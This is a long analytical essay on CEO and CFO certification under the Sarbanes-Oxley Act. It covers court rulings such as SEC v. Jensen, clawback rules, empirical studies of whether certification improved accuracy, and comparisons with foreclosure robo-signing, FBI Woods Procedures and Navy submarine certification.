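The Ninth Circuit considered this question in *U.S. SEC v. Jensen* (2016). Basin Water made equipment for purifying drinking water. The SEC alleged that Basin's chief executive, Peter Jensen, and its finance chief, Thomas Tekulve, had overstated the company's revenue, partly by counting sales that were not yet final. It also alleged that Basin, with no reasonable expectation of repayment, had lent other entities money to buy its equipment. The trial judge threw out the certification claim because he read the rule as requiring only that the officers sign. He then tried the other claims without a jury and found for the two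 men.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed about the rule. It looked up "certify" in a dictionary and concluded that "by definition, one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant." An officer can therefore violate the rule by signing a false certificate, not only by failing to sign one. The court did not decide whether Jensen and Tekulve were liable. It sent the case back for a jury trial because the SEC had been entitled to one.

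Taken literally, the sentence about ignorance would prevent most executives from certifying anything, since the chief executive of the pump company knows nothing about nearly all of its 20,000 sales. It also conflicts with the knowledge qualifier, which allows for such ignorance. The Ninth Circuit quoted the qualifier but did not explain how it fits with the dictionary definition.

Later in the opinion, the court wrote more modestly that an officer needs "a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate." This standard is probably the best way to reconcile the two. The chief executive does not have to know that each sale is genuine, but she must have done enough to justify believing that the total is right. The qualifier would then protect her if a sound process failed to reveal a lie, but not if she had no process. But "based on my knowledge" does not mention a process, and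 another court could decide that an honest belief is enough, however weak its basis.

The court also declined to decide what state of mind makes an officer liable, because neither side had argued the point. It noted that another appeals court had found no scienter requirement in a related rule against falsifying a company's books. Judge Carlos Bea agreed with the result but wrote separately that the SEC should have to prove knowledge or at least recklessness. He thought the word "false" itself implies an intention to mislead. He also pointed out that when the SEC issued the rule in 2002, it listed the laws under which it or investors could pursue a false certificate, and he read all of them as requiring knowledge or recklessness.

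Bea's argument from the word "false" is weak, since people call a statement false when it is merely wrong. The 2002 list is better evidence of what the SEC meant, though the SEC wrote only that officers "potentially could be" liable in those ways and did not rule out others. If Bea is right, the rule adds little to the law of fraud. If carelessness is enough for liability, the rule is the main way to hold an officer liable for a false certificate when she neither lied nor ignored a warning.

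The Ninth Circuit came close to answering the question two years later, in *SEC v. Willie Gault* (2018). Gault, the chief executive of Heart Tronics, had certified that he was responsible for the company's internal controls and had evaluated them, but he testified at trial that he "didn't know what internal controls were" when he signed. The jury found him liable under Rule 13a-14, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Gault objected that the quarterly report he had certified was accurate, but this did not help him because what he had certified about himself was false.

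The trial judge imposed penalties of only $6,500 for the false certificate and for negligent fraud, because neither required the jury to find anything about Gault's state of mind. The penalty for evading the company's controls, which the jury found he had done knowingly, was $65,000. The judge also ordered him to give up $101,000 of investors' money, with interest, and barred him from running a public company until he could show that he knew the securities laws.

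The *Gault* decision suggests that the SEC can win without proving knowledge or recklessness. But it is not binding precedent, and its facts are extreme. Someone who certifies that he has evaluated something he can't define could easily count as reckless anyway.

### Repaying bonuses without personal fault

Section 304 of the Act applies when misconduct causes a company to break its financial reporting obligations so seriously that it has to restate its accounts. The chief executive and finance chief must then repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received from the company in the twelve months after it first published the false accounts, and hand over any profit they made from selling its shares in that time. Recovering pay that an executive has already received is called a clawback.

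The trial judge in *Jensen* held that the two officers owed nothing because the misconduct was not theirs. The Ninth Circuit reversed that holding too. It read the statute to require misconduct by the company, and found that Congress had considered but not enacted a version limited to officers who had themselves engaged in misconduct. In the court's view, the statute's purpose was to stop executives from keeping money they had not earned, whoever was to blame for the false figures.

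The court did not define "misconduct". Bea would have required an employee to have intentionally broken a law or standard in the course of their work. In a Texas case he mentioned, a company had filed false accounts, but its staff had relied in good faith on the outside auditor, and the court found no misconduct. On his definition, the officers would lose their pay after a junior employee's deliberate fraud, but not after an honest mistake.

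In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress added a second clawback that, unlike the first, does not require misconduct. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, it covers three years of pay instead of twelve months and requires only that a company paid an executive too much because of erroneous data. The SEC adopted the final rule in October 2022, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required listed companies to adopt recovery policies by 1 December 2023. The rule covers a company's other executive officers as well as the two who sign. The SEC could narrow the rule, but only Congress could abolish the underlying requirement, because it comes from a statute.

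The later clawback is broader than Section 304 but recovers less. It takes only the pay that the executive would not have received on the corrected figures, whereas Section 304 takes the whole bonus.

### One false report and four signers

Suppose salespeople at the pump company secretly promise a hundred distributors that they can return what they buy. The company counts these sales as revenue and reports $400 million for the quarter, which is $24 million too much. It later has to restate its accounts. Within a year of the original report, the chief executive received a $1 million bonus. On the correct figures, she would have received $700,000.

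Imagine four people in her job. The first approved the promises herself. The second received a memo from the head of collections, who warned that many distributors were refusing to pay because the sales staff had told them they could return the pumps. She signed that afternoon without replying. The third received no warning, but she certified that she had evaluated the disclosure controls without looking at the results, which would have shown her that nobody asked the sales staff about side letters. The fourth had made sure that someone asked the sales staff about them. When she questioned a rise in unpaid invoices, her sales managers lied and produced forged letters from the distributors.

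| Chief executive | Section 906 | Securities fraud | Rule 13a-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied | Up to 20 years and $5 million | Liable | Liable |
| Ignored the memo | Only if a jury finds that she knew | Liable if a court considers her reckless | Liable if reckless |
| Was careless | No | Probably not | Unsettled, but her claim to have evaluated the controls is a risk |
| Was diligent but deceived | No | No | Probably not |

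The outcome is hardest to predict for the executive who ignored the memo. Criminal courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a prosecutor might argue that she suspected the truth and chose not to look. But if she thought the head of collections was exaggerating, she did not commit the crime. The memo is a much stronger red flag than anything in *Garfield* because it gave her direct notice of the promises, and investors who obtained it would have a good chance of pleading recklessness. Without it, their case might look no stronger than the pension fund's.

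All four would have to repay the full $1 million under Section 304 because the salespeople deliberately deceived the company's accountants. If the promises had resulted from an innocent misunderstanding of the accounting rules, Section 304 would probably not apply, and each of the four would owe $300,000 under the stock exchange rules. The diligent executive has no claim to the $300,000 she received for revenue that did not exist. But she can fairly object to repaying the other $700,000 under Section 304, since she would have earned it on honest figures, and taking it looks more like a penalty than the return of unearned money.

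Even if the sales managers had given her false sub-certificates, they could not violate Rule 13a-14 as signers, because the rule requires a certificate only from the company's two top officers. The SEC would have to pursue the managers for fraud or for helping the company file false reports. Robert Zito, a New York lawyer who reviewed the first five years of cases in 2007, found none in which the SEC had based a violation on an inaccurate sub-certificate (Zito, in *SOX 302 Certifications*). He also doubted that the two officers could escape liability for a restatement simply because they had relied on sub-certificates.

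### Does the law reward ignorance?

A penalty that depends on knowledge gives an executive some reason to avoid learning about problems. If the head of collections knows that the chief executive dislikes written warnings, he may never send the memo, and then investors will have no red flag to point to.

In 2006 a federal court in Washington State considered this objection in a lawsuit against a company called WatchGuard. Investors argued that Congress had passed the Act partly to abolish the "head-in-the-sand" defence. As Zito recounts, the judge accepted that certification makes it somewhat more reasonable to regard an officer who claims ignorance as deliberately reckless. But the investors still had to plead facts suggesting that the officer knew the truth or had deliberately avoided it, and their claim failed. Ignorance therefore remains a good defence in private lawsuits unless the plaintiff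 can show that it was deliberate.

The duty to design and evaluate controls is a better answer to the objection, because the knowledge qualifier does not cover it. If an executive claims to have made an evaluation she never looked at, that part of her certificate is a knowing falsehood, and the SEC could probably satisfy even Bea's stricter test. In a similar case described by the lawyer Cydney Posner, the SEC alleged that a chief executive had signed a report and its certificate without reading either (Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*). The accusations also included forged auditors' reports, but Posner pointed out that the SEC could bring the certification charge over far less serious conduct.

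Bea saw Section 304 as reinforcing the same duty. If the controls fail to stop an employee's deliberate wrongdoing, or to catch it before the company publishes its accounts, the officers responsible for those controls lose their bonuses even if they did not know about the wrongdoing. This gives them a financial reason to find out.

The SEC rarely enforces the duty on its own. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) examined more than two decades of enforcement and found that cases against top officers of the large American companies in the S&P 500 were "nearly nonexistent". Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under Rule 13a-14 from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year. In the rule's history, it had apparently brought only one case against an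 officer for knowing misconduct based on the certificate alone, and it had never brought such a case for negligence.

Steinberg and Steinberg believe that the rule covers negligence and that the SEC's restraint is deliberate policy. The low numbers do not prove that many false certificates went unpunished, since nobody knows how many there were. The SEC may also be reluctant to test a question that *Jensen* left open. It has settled many certification claims that alleged only negligence, but when an officer refuses to settle, it adds a fraud claim. Its case then depends less on the certificate, and courts seldom have to decide whether negligence is enough.

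A 2003 law review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002*, proposed extending the criminal law to recklessness. An executive who ignored an obvious warning could then go to prison even if prosecutors couldn't prove that she believed it. This would make wilful blindness much riskier, but a jury that already knows about the fraud may find a warning far more obvious than it seemed at the time. Executives might respond by investigating more warnings, or by ensuring that fewer are put in writing.

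Under current law, a cynical executive is safer with a well-documented process that seldom turns up bad news than with complete ignorance, which Gault showed can sound very bad in court. She could read the evaluation every quarter, collect her sub-certificates, ask a few general questions and sign. To hold her liable for anything beyond her bonus, the SEC would probably have to show that the evaluation was too shallow to support what she certified, and it has hardly ever brought a case on that basis alone.

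## Did certification make financial statements more accurate?

Companies probably manipulate their accounts less than they did in 2001, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to certification. The same law created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, restricted the other work that auditors could sell to their clients, and lengthened prison sentences for fraud. From late 2004 it also made larger companies pay for an audit of their internal controls. Even without a new law, the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2002 gave other accounting firms a strong reason to be more careful.

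All public companies have had to certify their financial statements since the end of August 2002, so researchers have had no uncertified group to compare them with. If Congress had required certificates from a random half of the companies, researchers could have compared the two halves to find out whether certification made the statements more accurate.

### The SEC's order of June 2002

The closest thing to a test of certification alone is an order that the SEC issued on 27 June 2002, a month before the Act became law. It covered 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. Their chief executives and chief financial officers had to swear that the company's 2001 annual report and its later reports were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. About 690 of the companies had to comply by 14 August.

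Most of these reports were already public, so the oath could not make them more accurate. Researchers instead asked whether investors treated it as news. They used event studies, which compare a share's return on a given day with the return that its past behaviour would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The researcher estimates α and β from earlier months. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1 rises 1.5 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is 0.5 percent, or 50 basis points.

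In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied 688 companies that faced the August certification deadline. They found no significant abnormal stock return when officers certified, or just after the deadline at companies whose officers had not certified. Haslem's explanation was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (quoted in Yeager 2007, *FSU researcher*). This explanation fits the companies that failed to certify, which were all either bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble.

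Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, got a different result for banks. Her 2005 paper, *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined 40 companies that own banks, all of which certified on time. Their shares gained an average of 0.2 to 0.3 percent on the day each certified, which could have been chance. But the first two to certify, on 31 July, gained 2.2 to 2.45 percent, and banks that had not yet certified also rose that day. Hirtle reasoned that once two banks had certified, investors expected the others to follow, so she added each bank's return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day. The total was 0.85 to 1 percent and was statistically significant.

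The rise on 31 July may have had nothing to do with certification. The President had signed the Act the day before, and Hirtle chose that date because of a pattern in her first results. But she also checked the 25 next-largest bank companies, which the order did not cover, and found no significant gain. If the new law or other banking news had caused the rise, those companies should have gained too.

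Her evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next year or so, analysts' earnings forecasts for the certifying banks moved closer together than their forecasts for the smaller banks did. But the smaller banks also had to certify from the end of August, so certification can hardly explain a difference that persisted through 2003.

Hirtle attributes the contrast with other companies to banks being unusually hard for outsiders to judge. Investors can see a manufacturer's customers and factories fairly easily, but few can tell whether a bank's business loans are sound. Consistent with this, the gains were larger at banks with more business and commercial property loans, and at banks whose creditworthiness the rating agencies disagreed about. There was also reason to expect smaller gains at banks, since regulators already review their figures.

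The disagreement extends beyond banks. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, studied companies under the same order and found positive abnormal returns on average for those that certified by the deadline. They also found that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices narrowed. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that other traders know more than they do, so a narrower gap suggests that they were less worried about hidden information. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, had used Arthur Andersen, or counted revenue aggressively.

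Bhattacharya and colleagues may have missed a real effect. Paul Griffin, a management professor at the University of California, Davis, sent the SEC a study he had written with David Lont (Griffin 2003). Griffin and Lont objected that the earlier researchers had compared each day's price movement with an average that included the certification days, which makes an unusual day look more normal. The earlier researchers had also not allowed for earnings announcements on some of the same days, and had treated companies that missed the deadline as a separate kind of company, though many were merely late. If certification pushed some shares up and others down, the average return could be close to zero even though investors had reacted strongly.

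Griffin and Lont measured the size of price movements in either direction and found unusually large ones around the SEC's order, the passage of the Act and the first certificates. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost, and he did not take the movements as a sign of trust.

The test also did not cleanly isolate the effect of the SEC's order, because the first certificates under the Act were arriving on 14 August along with those the order required, as a former SEC lawyer explained in PBS's *Vouching for Veracity*. Still, an oath plausibly reassured investors about companies whose accounts they had reason to doubt. That would not show that the accounts were accurate, because a false oath would have reassured investors just as much if they believed it.

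### From manipulated accounts to manipulated business decisions

Studies of earnings management look for manipulation in the accounts themselves. Most concentrate on accruals, the part of a company's earnings that does not match the cash it received or paid. When the pump company ships $240,000 of pumps in March and the distributor pays in June, the first-quarter revenue is an accrual. Most accruals are legitimate, but many rest on estimates, and a manager can raise profit by assuming, for example, that more customers will pay.

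Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, examined 8,157 non-financial companies between 1987 and 2005. They calculated each company's total accruals for a year by subtracting its operating cash flow from its earnings. Then they estimated what was normal for its industry in that year:

accruals / A = k₁(1/A) + k₂(change in revenue / A) + k₃(property and equipment / A) + ε

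A is the company's total assets at the end of the previous year, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the values that best fit the industry. The remainder, ε, is the part of accruals that the company's growth and equipment do not explain. Researchers call it discretionary accruals and use it to estimate manipulation. If the pump company earned $40 million and took in $25 million of cash, its accruals would be $15 million. If the equation predicted $9 million, the other $6 million would count as discretionary.

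Cohen and colleagues found that manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987, was especially high in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. But real earnings management, in which managers change the business itself to reach a profit target, had been declining before the Act and rose significantly afterward. Companies that only just met a target, such as the previous year's earnings or analysts' forecasts, showed the same switch. In a survey they cite, 80 percent of the managers who responded said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target.

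Suppose the pump company is $3 million short of its target. If the finance chief invents $3 million of sales, her certificate is false. If she cancels $3 million of maintenance, the saving is real, so she can truthfully certify the profit, though the company may pay much more when its machines break down. The certificate covers whether the accounts describe the business fairly, not whether the managers ran it well. So the Act may have made accounts more accurate partly by encouraging this second kind of manipulation, which is harder to detect and which Cohen and colleagues consider more costly to shareholders.

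They did not claim that certification alone caused the change. They thought accrual manipulation might have declined because of the Act's penalties or because of the bad publicity and legal costs that followed the scandals. The measure is also imprecise, since an unusual but honest year can look like manipulation. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, re-examined the study and extended it beyond 2005. They had mixed success replicating the original results. They supported many of the study's conclusions, but found that the decline in accrual earnings management and the increase in real earnings management depended on some analytical choices. They also found weaker evidence after the Act that companies substitute one method for the other.

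Comparing companies in the same years avoids some of these problems. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, described one such comparison to a House subcommittee in June 2025. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham (2025) says a researcher compared companies just above and just below the size at which they had to comply with Section 404's control audit, and those above it had lower discretionary accruals. Officers in both groups signed certificates, so the difference is evidence for the control requirements. Certification may have helped both groups too, but this comparison could not show that.

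### Fewer restatements

When a company restates its accounts, it admits that the earlier version was wrong. Restatements peaked at 1,788 in 2006, according to Cunningham, and public companies disclosed 479 in 2024. The number of companies also fell, but by much less. There was roughly one restatement for every four companies in 2006 and one for every twelve in 2024, based on the SEC's counts of companies reporting on domestic forms.

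Cunningham nevertheless argues that the Act has not materially reduced errors. He points out that restatements are rising again, up 10 percent in 2024 and more than 25 percent since 2020. At the same hearing, John Coates, a Harvard law professor and former general counsel of the SEC, read the longer trend more favourably. *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025) attributes the early surge in restatements to better audits and the later decline to better controls and reporting.

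Coates's explanation is possible because the number of restatements depends on both how many accounts are wrong and how many of the errors somebody finds. Suppose 1,000 companies publish wrong figures and auditors catch 10 percent of them, producing 100 restatements. If a new law cuts the number of wrong reports to 600 but auditors catch 30 percent, restatements rise to 180 even though accounts have become more accurate. Similarly, a fall in restatements could mean that auditors have become less thorough.

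The long decline still fits Coates's account better than Cunningham's. For missed errors alone to explain a fall that large, auditors would have had to become far worse at finding them. But some of the remaining errors may be deliberate. More than half of the restatements in 2024 affected profit or retained earnings, and 65 percent of those lowered the reported figure. Honest mistakes should understate profit about as often as they overstate it, although auditors may look harder for overstatements.

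### The argument over cost

According to Cunningham, compliance cost larger companies an average of $7.3 million and smaller ones $1.5 million in the Act's early years. He says companies have recently budgeted an average of $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year for compliance, and that costs are rising. Coates replies that costs have not risen faster than inflation since 2007, when the PCAOB let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. He says inflation-adjusted audit fees were nearly flat from 2012 to 2021 and did not rise in 2022 or 2023.

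Both can be right about the dollar figures. But Cunningham cites Protiviti surveys in which hours rose along with costs through 2022, and inflation can't explain the extra hours. However, Protiviti is not a neutral source, and a company may spend more hours on its controls because its business has become more complicated.

The burden on small companies is easier to establish. Cunningham reports average costs of about $2 million for companies with a public float above $10 billion, and about $1 million for those below $1 billion. At those averages, a large company spends less than 0.02 percent of its float and a small one more than 0.1 percent.

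Cunningham also blames the decline in the number of public companies partly on regulatory costs, and partly on mergers and the growth of private credit. Coates counters that more companies went public in 2021 than in any other year, long after the Act took effect. The Act therefore probably doesn't stop most companies from listing, though some small ones may still find compliance too expensive.

A decade earlier, Coates and the accounting scholar Suraj Srinivasan had reviewed the wider research, more than 120 papers, in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They reported that surveys of informed people pointed to better financial reporting, and that the direct costs had been substantial but had fallen over time. According to The D&O Diary's summary of the review, *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), many of the dire consequences that critics had predicted did not occur, but it was hard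 to show that the Act had been beneficial overall. Investors seem to have expected a net benefit, since *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2007) found that investors who lobbied over the Act's detailed rules overwhelmingly wanted strict ones.

The certificate itself accounts for little of the cost. Cunningham would keep the certificate and give it more regulatory weight, while exempting more companies from the auditor's attestation. He argues that auditors spend so much time documenting controls that they neglect difficult accounting judgments, which often lead to restatements. But the attestation also makes the officers' own statements about controls more reliable. Whether the attestation is worth its price depends partly on how often it reveals a problem before that problem causes errors in the accounts.

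### Do control reports warn investors in time?

Internal control reports seldom warn investors about the problems that later lead to serious restatements. Cunningham cites figures from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents accounting firms, on restatements so serious that the company told investors to stop relying on its earlier accounts. Between 2013 and 2022, only 8 to 26 percent of the control reports issued before such a restatement mentioned any of the accounting issues behind it. In most years, 50 to 60 percent of companies reported a material weakness after the restatement.

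In 2012 the accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber examined companies whose restatements resulted from weak controls. Most of the companies had not disclosed a material weakness until after they restated. The weaknesses had existed when the companies published the wrong figures, so management had either failed to find them or not reported them.

These studies start with companies that restated, so they leave out companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it in time. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 companies with serious weaknesses. Sixty disclose them and repair them before any material error gets into the accounts. The other forty disclose nothing, and twenty of them later restate. A researcher who looks only at those twenty will conclude that control reports never give a warning, because the sample excludes the sixty companies that gave one and avoided an error.

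Companies that disclose a weakness do not always fix it quickly. Cunningham describes a study of 733 companies that reported material weaknesses through 2006. Only 59 percent corrected them within a year, and 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness three years later.

Since 2014, management at a little over a fifth of all companies has reported ineffective controls. Among companies exempt from the auditor's attestation, the share is around 40 percent. Cunningham takes such figures as evidence that control audits have not improved reporting, but the companies without the audit are the ones that report more weaknesses. They are also smaller and have fewer accountants, which alone could explain the difference.

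An executive who discloses a control weakness may put herself at a disadvantage. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu (2015) compared companies that had disclosed control weaknesses before a restatement with companies that had not. They found no evidence that the companies that had not disclosed suffered heavier penalties. Class actions and management departures were more common at the companies that had. A likely reason is that officers accused of recklessness can't say they had no warning once their company has announced that its controls are defective.

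Suppose disclosing a weakness costs a company D at once, through a lower share price and extra audit work. Let q be the chance that a misstatement later comes to light. If it does, the penalty is T for a company that disclosed the weakness and S for one that stayed silent. Silence is then the cheaper choice whenever

S − T < D / q

With D at $1 million and q at 10 percent, disclosure is worthwhile only if the penalty for silence (S) exceeds the penalty after disclosure (T) by at least $10 million. If S is smaller than T, as the 2015 results suggest, silence is cheaper no matter how likely the company is to get caught.

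The size of D is disputed. Coates cites research in which companies' cost of raising money from shareholders changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after auditors confirmed a change in how well their controls worked. Cunningham finds little evidence that disclosing a weakness generally raises this cost. The calculation also leaves out the main benefit of disclosure: it may push management to repair the control and so reduce q. Companies that disclosed may also have had worse problems than those that kept quiet, in which case they would have faced more lawsuits anyway.

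An officer who knows about a material weakness must by law disclose it, but the incentive to avoid disclosure may lead her to order a shallower evaluation, or to decide that a failing is only a significant deficiency, which she need not disclose to investors. The SEC rarely brings a case over a poor evaluation alone, so the threat of a penalty does little to offset that incentive.

### Does signing make people more honest?

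Some of the hope for certification rests on psychology. A person who has to sign a statement may feel more responsible for it, even if nobody is likely to sue her. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published a well-known study that seemed to support a version of this idea. They reported that people were more honest on forms they signed at the top, before filling them in, than on forms they signed at the bottom. Some of the evidence came from a car insurer's customers, who had to report how far they had driven.

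In 2020 the five researchers and two colleagues published several new experiments, including a much larger repeat of one of the original experiments, and found no effect. The following year, the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 study.

The retraction removes one reason to think that signing has a psychological effect, but it does not prove that certificates are useless. The study mainly concerned where on the form people signed. A driver filling in an insurance form is also in a very different position from a chief executive who signs under threat of prison after weeks of meetings with lawyers and auditors.

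### Separating the certificate from the other reforms

The share-price studies come closest to isolating the effect of certification, but they measure what investors believed. Studies of accruals and restatements measure accuracy more directly, though they cannot separate out that effect. A few researchers have tried to isolate the effect of certification while also measuring accuracy more directly.

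Cunningham cites a 2023 study that found that financial reporting improved with compliance with Section 302 but not with Section 404. He considers this plausible because executives commit most accounting fraud, so a rule aimed at them should do more than a rule aimed at auditors. The result seems to conflict with the size comparison he also cites, in which the companies subject to Section 404 had lower discretionary accruals. Since every company must comply with Section 302, researchers have to compare companies that complied well with those that complied badly, and the companies that complied well may simply have had better managers.

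Where certification is voluntary, companies that sign can be compared with those that do not. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies whose officers chose to certify were less likely to inflate their earnings. But honest executives have less to fear from signing, so the signature may have identified them without changing anyone's behaviour. A compulsory certificate does not even identify honest executives, because dishonest ones have to sign too.

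In a 2006 survey that The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* cites, 68 percent of auditors said the certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting. Auditors had seen how executives behaved before and after the change, which few researchers can do, but they also earned more because of the reforms. In a 2005 survey that Coates cites, 83 percent of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that the Act as a whole had increased investors' confidence, but only 33 percent agreed that it had reduced fraud.

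The SEC's 2026 proposals could produce better evidence on the narrower question of whether certification works without an outside check. If the SEC raises the threshold for the auditor's attestation, researchers will be able to compare companies just below the new threshold with those just above it. Executives in both groups sign the same certificate, but only the companies above the threshold would need the attestation. If accounts below the threshold become less accurate, that will suggest that the certificate had depended on the attestation.

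## Where else do officials certify what they have not checked themselves?

Every public company had to adopt the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate at about the same time, so we can't tell from its record which parts of the arrangement matter most. We can compare it, to some extent, with certificates signed by bank employees, defence contractors, admirals and FBI agents, who also vouch for things that other people have checked or should have checked, but under quite different rules. The results range from a $25 billion legal settlement to more than sixty years without a repeat of the accident that led to one set of rules.

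### Thousands of affidavits a month

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, lenders had to go to court to foreclose, which means taking a home whose owner has stopped paying the mortgage. Someone at the mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, would swear in an affidavit that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind. Judges usually decided these cases without a trial, so the outcome depended heavily on the affidavit. The signers generally had to swear that they had reviewed the borrower's account and personally knew how much was due.

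In 2009 and 2010 several of these people testified about how they worked. Kelly Anderson's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), written for the federal housing department's inspector general, describes a team leader at Ally Financial who signed 400 affidavits a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without looking at the supporting documents. Eight hours of nothing but signing would have given him 72 seconds for each. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that a OneWest Bank employee spent at most 30 seconds on a document, without reading it first. One Bank of America manager signed 67,908 documents in two years, according to Swanson's *OIG Audit*.

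Beth Ann Cottrell was one of the managers at JPMorgan Chase who together signed about 18,000 documents a month, according to the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell*. She testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge." A chief executive could say much the same about her company's accounts and could still properly sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, because she vouches for the figures only as far as she knows. The foreclosure affidavit had no such limit. Anyone who signed it without looking at the account had sworn to something false, even if the borrower owed the full amount.

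Ally's GMAC Mortgage relied on this distinction in its defence. In a statement in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, it called the problem a procedural error and said its internal review had found no misstatement of details such as loan balances. That may have been true of its own loans, but the housing department's reviewers found unsupported or wrongly calculated debts at Bank of America and Chase, and signers who never opened the accounts could not tell which affidavits had these problems.

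The law also required a notary to watch each person sign. Notaries at Bank of America, Chase and Wells Fargo routinely stamped affidavits without watching the signing, and some at Wells Fargo stamped documents that nobody had signed yet. These notaries had other jobs at the same companies. Wells Fargo and Chase also gave employees titles such as vice president just so they could sign. Two Bank of America employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notaries and that management told them to carry on, though one of the managers did not recall it.

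In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with five large mortgage servicers, including more than $20 billion in relief for borrowers. The servicers had to train the people who sign affidavits and make sure that they had reviewed reliable evidence and knew what they were swearing to. The settlement kept the demanding wording of the affidavits and required servicers to do the work that would make it true. It could instead have changed the wording to something a busy official can honestly sign, such as a statement that they had asked the people responsible, which is roughly how reports under the Clean Water Act work.

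### A document for every fact

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has had a much stricter rule on paper. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, it can wiretap or search a suspected agent of a foreign power if a special court approves. The court hears only from the government, and the target rarely gets a chance to dispute the facts later. In 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications, and the next year the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures.

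The agent on the case must keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form affirming that they have checked each statement against the file. A manager at headquarters verifies, under penalty of perjury, any facts that only headquarters can check. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to gather foreign intelligence and that normal methods could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or a senior deputy then approves the application. These top officials rely on all the facts in the application but do not certify each one. The court authorised more than 7,000 applications between January 2015 and March 2020, more than five per working day.

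In December 2019 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) published a review of four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The review found 17 significant errors or omissions, Ryan Lucas reported for NPR. The inspector general then examined 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual.

It was not, at least in how badly people had followed the procedure. In March 2020 the inspector general reported that the FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29 applications. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in each of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. After its own review, the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors and judged four of them material. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021)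 added another 209 statements that lacked adequate support in the file, though the FBI later found support elsewhere. When the FBI inventoried its files for the 7,000 applications, at least 183 were missing or incomplete.

The department maintained that none of the 209 errors in the 29 applications, including the four material ones, undermined the court's decisions, but it was assessing its own work. One of the applications with a material error said that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that he had said so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. The inspector general did not look for omissions of that kind. Checking each statement against a file is a poor way to find them, because nobody has to file a document for a fact that the application leaves out. The auditors also chose the 29 applications by judgment instead of at random, so the error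 rate in the rest might have been higher or lower.

The audit's findings about supervisors are the most useful for anyone designing a certificate. Each supervisor had signed a statement that the file supported every fact, but the files generally did not show how thoroughly the supervisor had checked. DOJ OIG thought the errors occurred mainly because the FBI and the Justice Department had not sufficiently emphasised rigorous supervisory review. FBI lawyers re-examined a limited number of applications every six months, but neither organisation made full use of the findings.

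After the Page review, the FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions, and the bureau set up an internal auditing office in 2020. New accuracy rules that took effect in July 2021 extended the Woods Procedures to requests for business records and for data about whom a target communicates with. In 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which requires sworn statements of fact. The applicant must also certify, to the best of his knowledge, that the Justice Department's lawyers have been told about anything that might reasonably call the application's accuracy into question. This certification addresses omissions more directly than the Woods file does. Finding out whether errors have become rarer would take another audit like the one in 2021.

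### How the Navy certifies a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank during a deep-dive test with 129 people aboard. Navy tests had contained a warning, according to the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) to a congressional committee. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors examined 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which would mean more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, but the exact cause is still uncertain. The U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did the Thresher Disaster Court of Inquiry Find*, which presents a volunteer team's study of the inquiry's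 testimony, connects the loss to an increase in operating depth.

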